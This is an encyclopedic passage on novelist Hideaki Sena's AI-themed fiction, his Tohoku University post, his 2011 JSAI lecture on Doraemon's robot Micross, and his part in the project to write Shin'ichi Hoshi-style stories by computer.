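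In an ordinary locked-room mystery, the puzzle is how the killer got in or out. The locked room here also fits Descartes' view that each of us is sure of our own thoughts but has to infer everyone else's, which makes every mind a room that nobody else can enter. The victim's first name is also connected to Descartes, whose daughter Francine died at the age of five. According to a later legend, he travelled with a mechanical doll in her likeness until a frightened ship's captain threw it overboard.

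Kenichi returned in the story collection *The 9th Day* (2006). One story takes its title from Edgar Allan Poe's essay on Maelzel's chess player, a famous automaton that toured Europe and America with a human player hidden inside. Poe correctly argued that there must be a person in the machine, but one of his reasons was the mistaken belief that a true chess machine would always win.

### Later fiction

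Sena's fiction after 2006 is more varied. *Every Breath* (2008) is about a virtual world, and *Hope* (2011), *The Moon and the Sun* (2013) and *New Life* (2014) are collections of shorter work. He also wrote two novels based on comics he had loved as a boy, one based on Doraemon in 2011 and one about Tezuka's outlaw surgeon Black Jack in 2019.

He returned to artificial intelligence at length in *Pollock Seimeitai* ("Pollock Life Form"), a collection of four stories that Shinchosha published in February 2020. The test for machines is now creative or highly skilled work instead of murder. "Losing" is about an attempt to build a program for *shogi*, Japanese chess, that can resign well. A program had beaten a leading champion in 2017, so winning was no longer much of a challenge. Professionals who know they have lost often play on for a few moves to leave a position that does credit to both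 sides, then bow and concede. Maximising the chance of winning would not produce this behaviour, so the builders would have to give the program some idea of what the game means to the opponent.

The title story is about an AI that produces new work in the manner of a dead painter. The name presumably refers to Jackson Pollock, the American painter who dripped and poured paint onto canvases on the floor. In 1999 physicists reported that his drip paintings contain fractals, patterns that look similar at different scales and are also common in living things. If such a pattern gives a picture its sense of life, a machine could learn to produce that sense without having lived. But if the sense of life depends on knowing that somebody made the picture, viewers may lose it when they learn that an AI painted it.

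## Work with engineers and AI researchers

On 16 January 2006, five months after *Descartes' Locked Room* came out, Sena became a specially appointed professor (*tokunin kyoju*) in mechanical engineering at Tohoku University, where he had earned his doctorate in a very different subject. Japanese universities create such posts for a set task and usually for a fixed term. Sena's title put him in charge of "SF mechanical engineering planning".

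### The professorship at Tohoku

In a press notice on Sena's appointment, dated 24 February 2006, the engineering faculty said one of its aims was to create dreams for the children who would lead mechanical engineering in a hundred years. Children alive in 2006 would be too old to do that, so the faculty presumably meant that what children imagine now affects what people build much later. Astro Boy had already influenced Japanese roboticists in this way, so it made sense to hire a novelist who wrote about robots.

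The engineers also wanted Sena to get to know their researchers, students and projects as widely and deeply as he could, and then to explain the newest work to the public in simple terms, from an outsider's viewpoint. Less than six weeks after he started, they opened a website of conversations between Sena and the department's researchers. The notice doesn't name the researchers or their subjects. It also doesn't mention research or teaching among Sena's duties, so the post seems to have been closer to a writer's residency than to an ordinary chair.

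Sena suited the role better than most novelists would have. He had worked in laboratories and written popular books on mitochondria and robots. Specialists often can't tell which parts of their work outsiders will find hard, and Sena, who had not trained as an engineer, could stop them in conversation and ask. But the faculty had asked him to explain its research, which gave him little reason to question whether a project was worth doing.

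The "SF" in the title meant that the university had hired Sena as a science fiction writer, though he had told Lynch a few years earlier that he did not feel like one.

The notice gives no end date for the post. Sena had probably left by 2013, when he co-wrote two papers with AI researchers and gave his affiliation only as "writer". In 2008 he had published a collection of essays on robots with Keiso Shobo, an academic press.

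### Micross and Suneo

In June 2011, Sena gave an invited lecture titled "Why is Micross as intelligent as Suneo?" at the twenty-fifth annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) in Morioka. The conference took place three months after the earthquake and tsunami that devastated the region's coast. JSAI counted 641 attendees, 410 of whom came to present work.

Both names come from *Doraemon*, in which Fujiko's robot cat travels from the future to help a hapless boy called Nobita. Suneo is Nobita's rich and boastful classmate, and Micross is Suneo's toy robot. They appear together in *Nobita and the Steel Troops*, a long adventure that came out as a comic and a film in the mid-1980s. Sena had just turned it into a novel, which Shogakukan published in February 2011, shortly before a remake of the film reached cinemas. On its *Doraemon* page, the bookseller japanesebooks.jp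 describes the novel as "delicate and nostalgic".

Micross starts the story as a humanoid hobby robot with no mind of its own, until Doraemon gives it artificial intelligence. This makes Micross as intelligent as a human being in the comic, but as intelligent as Suneo in the 1986 film. For children in the cinema, the new line is a joke at Suneo's expense. In his abstract for the lecture, Sena argued that this slight difference could be one of the important points in writing science fiction about advanced AI today. He also asked what the possibilities and limits of thinking about "human-level" intelligence are.

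Sena left that as a question for the lecture, but the example suggests part of the answer. If an engineer promises a robot with human-level intelligence, hardly anyone asks which human, but if the engineer promises one as intelligent as Suneo, people immediately ask why he was chosen. The comic's phrase sounds like a single point on a scale, yet people vary widely on any such scale. A robot that matched a ten-year-old and a robot that matched the best surgeon in Japan would both be at human level, but they would not be equally useful to a hospital.

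A single scale may also be the wrong way to picture ability, because abilities don't rise and fall together. Suneo is good at flattery and at staying on the right side of Gian, the local bully, but he is little help when a situation calls for courage. Machines can be far more lopsided. In 2013 Sena and his co-authors wrote that a computer would soon beat a *shogi* champion, but that computers of the time could not write a full-length novel. The same machine could be above human level at one task and far below it at another, so an average of the two would not be informative.

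The vaguer phrase still has some use. From two words, a reader knows to expect a robot that can talk, follow a plan and cope with surprises roughly as a person would. A writer can't stop a story to give the test results of every machine in it. But the phrase causes problems when a writer or researcher mistakes it for a measurement.

Sena expected the keywords of the lecture to include embodiment, society, the future and creativity. Embodiment is the idea that intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world. Micross is a good test of this idea because he has a toy's body. Suppose that on the first day he reasons exactly as Suneo does. Suneo has learned much of what he knows about the world by getting hungry, growing up and feeling it when Gian hits him. Micross doesn't have those experiences, so after a year the two might no longer think alike at all, even if nobody had changed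 the robot's program. Someone who thinks intelligence depends only on the program would reply that Micross had just learned different facts.

Social position raises a similar problem. Suneo uses his cunning mostly on his friends, and it works because he has a place among them, with toys to lend and a rich family to boast about. A robot with the same cunning but no standing in the group would have little use for it. It is hard to say whether such a robot is as intelligent as Suneo or would be only if it had his place in the group.

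### A utopia with one designer

Sena opened his abstract with a bigger question from the same comic, whether a single human could design a utopian society of robots. He called this a tough subject and the comic a masterpiece.

In the story, a human scientist who has lost faith in people moves to an empty planet and builds two robots, Amu and Imu, the Adam and Eve of a new world. He gives them a drive to compete so that their descendants will keep improving. The descendants improve but also divide into masters and slaves. After freeing the slaves, the robots need other workers, so they send an army to Earth to capture humans. Nobita's friend Shizuka and a robot girl called Riruru, originally a spy for the invaders, travel back in time to ask the scientist to change his design. He begins to replace the competitive drive with concern for others but is too frail to finish, so Riruru completes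 the job. The army disappears, and so does Riruru, because the history that produced her no longer happened.

The first half is a fairly strong argument that one person can't do it. The scientist could decide what two robots wanted, but he couldn't foresee what a whole society would do with that desire over thousands of years. He also had no one to tell him he was wrong until two visitors arrived from the future, and real designers can't count on such visitors.

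The ending is harder to interpret. On one reading, it reverses the verdict, since the design fails only because the scientist chose the wrong drive, and a better choice fixes everything. But the comic shows almost nothing of the society that follows, and a world of robots who care about each other might fail in its own way. It also matters that a robot finishes the work. Perhaps the robots' society turns out better the second time because one of its own members helped create it, though she ceased to exist as a result. Sena does not commit to any of these readings in his abstract.

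The two questions in the lecture are closely related. A utopia that one person designs will reflect that person's idea of a good life, much as Micross, in the film, has the mind of one particular boy.

### Stories in the manner of Shin'ichi Hoshi

Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher at Future University Hakodate, spoke in the Morioka conference's public discussion on reconstruction after the earthquake. In September 2012 he launched a project to make a computer write fiction, and Sena joined it. The fiction was to be modelled on that of Shin'ichi Hoshi (1926–1997), who, like Komatsu, was one of the "Three Greats" of early Japanese science fiction. Hoshi wrote more than a thousand "short-shorts", stories of up to about 8,000 Japanese characters that usually end with a twist. The researchers called the project the Whimsical AI Project, subtitled "I Am a Writer", after two of Hoshi's titles.

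*An attempt at automatic composition of Shin'ichi Hoshi-like short short stories* (Matsubara, Sato and colleagues, 2013) sets out the plan. Sena is one of its nine authors and the only one without a university post. The paper doesn't specify who contributed what, so its opinions are the group's and not necessarily Sena's own.

The group chose Hoshi partly for convenience. His heirs were willing to supply electronic files of the stories, other researchers had already studied his plots, and he had written a good deal about how he worked. The choice also gave the project a target much like the film's description of Micross. The researchers set out to write like one particular man rather than at "human level", and a reader who knows his stories can actually judge the result.

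Computers had already produced haiku, paintings and music, but hardly anyone had tried prose. The group attributed this to fixed forms, which narrow the search. A haiku has seventeen sounds, and Japanese has roughly a hundred to choose from, which gives about 10³⁴ possible strings, already far too many to check one by one. A story of 8,000 characters drawn from 2,000 common ones has more than 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and prose has no syllable count to help a program avoid them.

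To generate ideas, Matsubara and his co-authors turned to a technique that Hoshi's pupil Yu Esaka had described. The writer lists pairs of words from older stories, each a describing word and a noun, then shifts one column against the other and looks for interesting new pairs. The researchers give "calling" and "echo" as an example of a pair. Adding two invented pairs, "sleeping guard" and "forgotten umbrella", and moving the nouns down one place, with the last going to the top, produces "calling umbrella", "sleeping echo" and "forgotten guard", the last of which could plausibly start a story.

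A computer can do the shifting instantly. A thousand pairs yield almost a million new combinations, and the researchers thought that a machine might find patterns people miss, because people who try to choose at random fall back on habits. But Esaka's method also requires someone to pick out the good combinations, which takes a writer's taste. The group admitted that the procedure was still too abstract to program. It named two main technical problems, getting new ideas and joining sentences into natural prose, the latter of which language models have since dealt with.

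The researchers planned to test the result by entering stories for literary prizes under a pen name, as if a person had written them. They entered two for the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award, which is named after the writer they took as their model. According to *The Whimsical A.I. Project*, on the official Shinichi Hoshi website, one passed the first round of preliminary selection.

Matsubara explained at a public meeting in Tokyo in March 2016 that people had supplied the framework of each story and the AI had turned it into text, according to Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission to Nikkei's "Seiichi Hoshi Award"* (2016). The AI therefore did not have to come up with an idea, which the group had considered the heart of a short-short. A rival team had divided the work the other way round, with the AI making up the story and people writing it down, so neither entry shows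 that a computer could both invent a story and write it.

The novelist Satoshi Hase, who has also won the Nihon SF Taisho Award, told the meeting that he was surprised by such well-formed prose. He thought the next difficulties would be characters and scene description. Dentsu-ho's report doesn't mention Sena, and he may have had no part in the entries. Sena's *Pollock Seimeitai* later brought together *shogi* and an AI working in the style of a dead artist. Matsubara's group had paired the same two challenges in 2013.

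### Human writers and machine writers

Sena was also the last of ten authors on a second paper, from October 2013, about what automatic fiction might do for readers. In *An attempt of automatic generation of short short stories by compures*, Matsubara, Nakashima and colleagues (2013) listed the drawbacks of human novelists from a customer's point of view. Novelists write slowly, their quality varies, their books can be expensive, and they don't always write the kind of story a given reader likes. A computer could produce stories cheaply, in bulk and to a reliable standard, and fit them to one person's taste. The group conceded that the stories might be formulaic, but argued that someone who loves the formula would be delighted to have more of it at any hour. They thought even a story that only one person in the world enjoyed would be worth producing.

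It is slightly surprising to find a professional novelist's name on this list. The group gave four advantages of computer authors, but for human authors it said only that readers look forward to good novels despite these problems. It still concluded that computers would not drive human writers out, because each kind of author has merits and drawbacks. But if machines really were cheaper, faster, more consistent and better suited to the reader, at least writers of formulaic fiction would have had reason to worry.

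A few lines earlier, the researchers cited Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" as a precedent for their computer author. In the story, the owners of a writing machine pay most of England's authors to stop writing, and the narrator, who is still refusing, listens to his children crying with hunger. This ending is close to the opposite of what the researchers predicted, and they don't discuss it in their paper.

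Sena put his name to this prediction nine years before ChatGPT appeared, when the group still thought that a computer could not write a novel. The prediction therefore does not show what he thinks of generative AI now.
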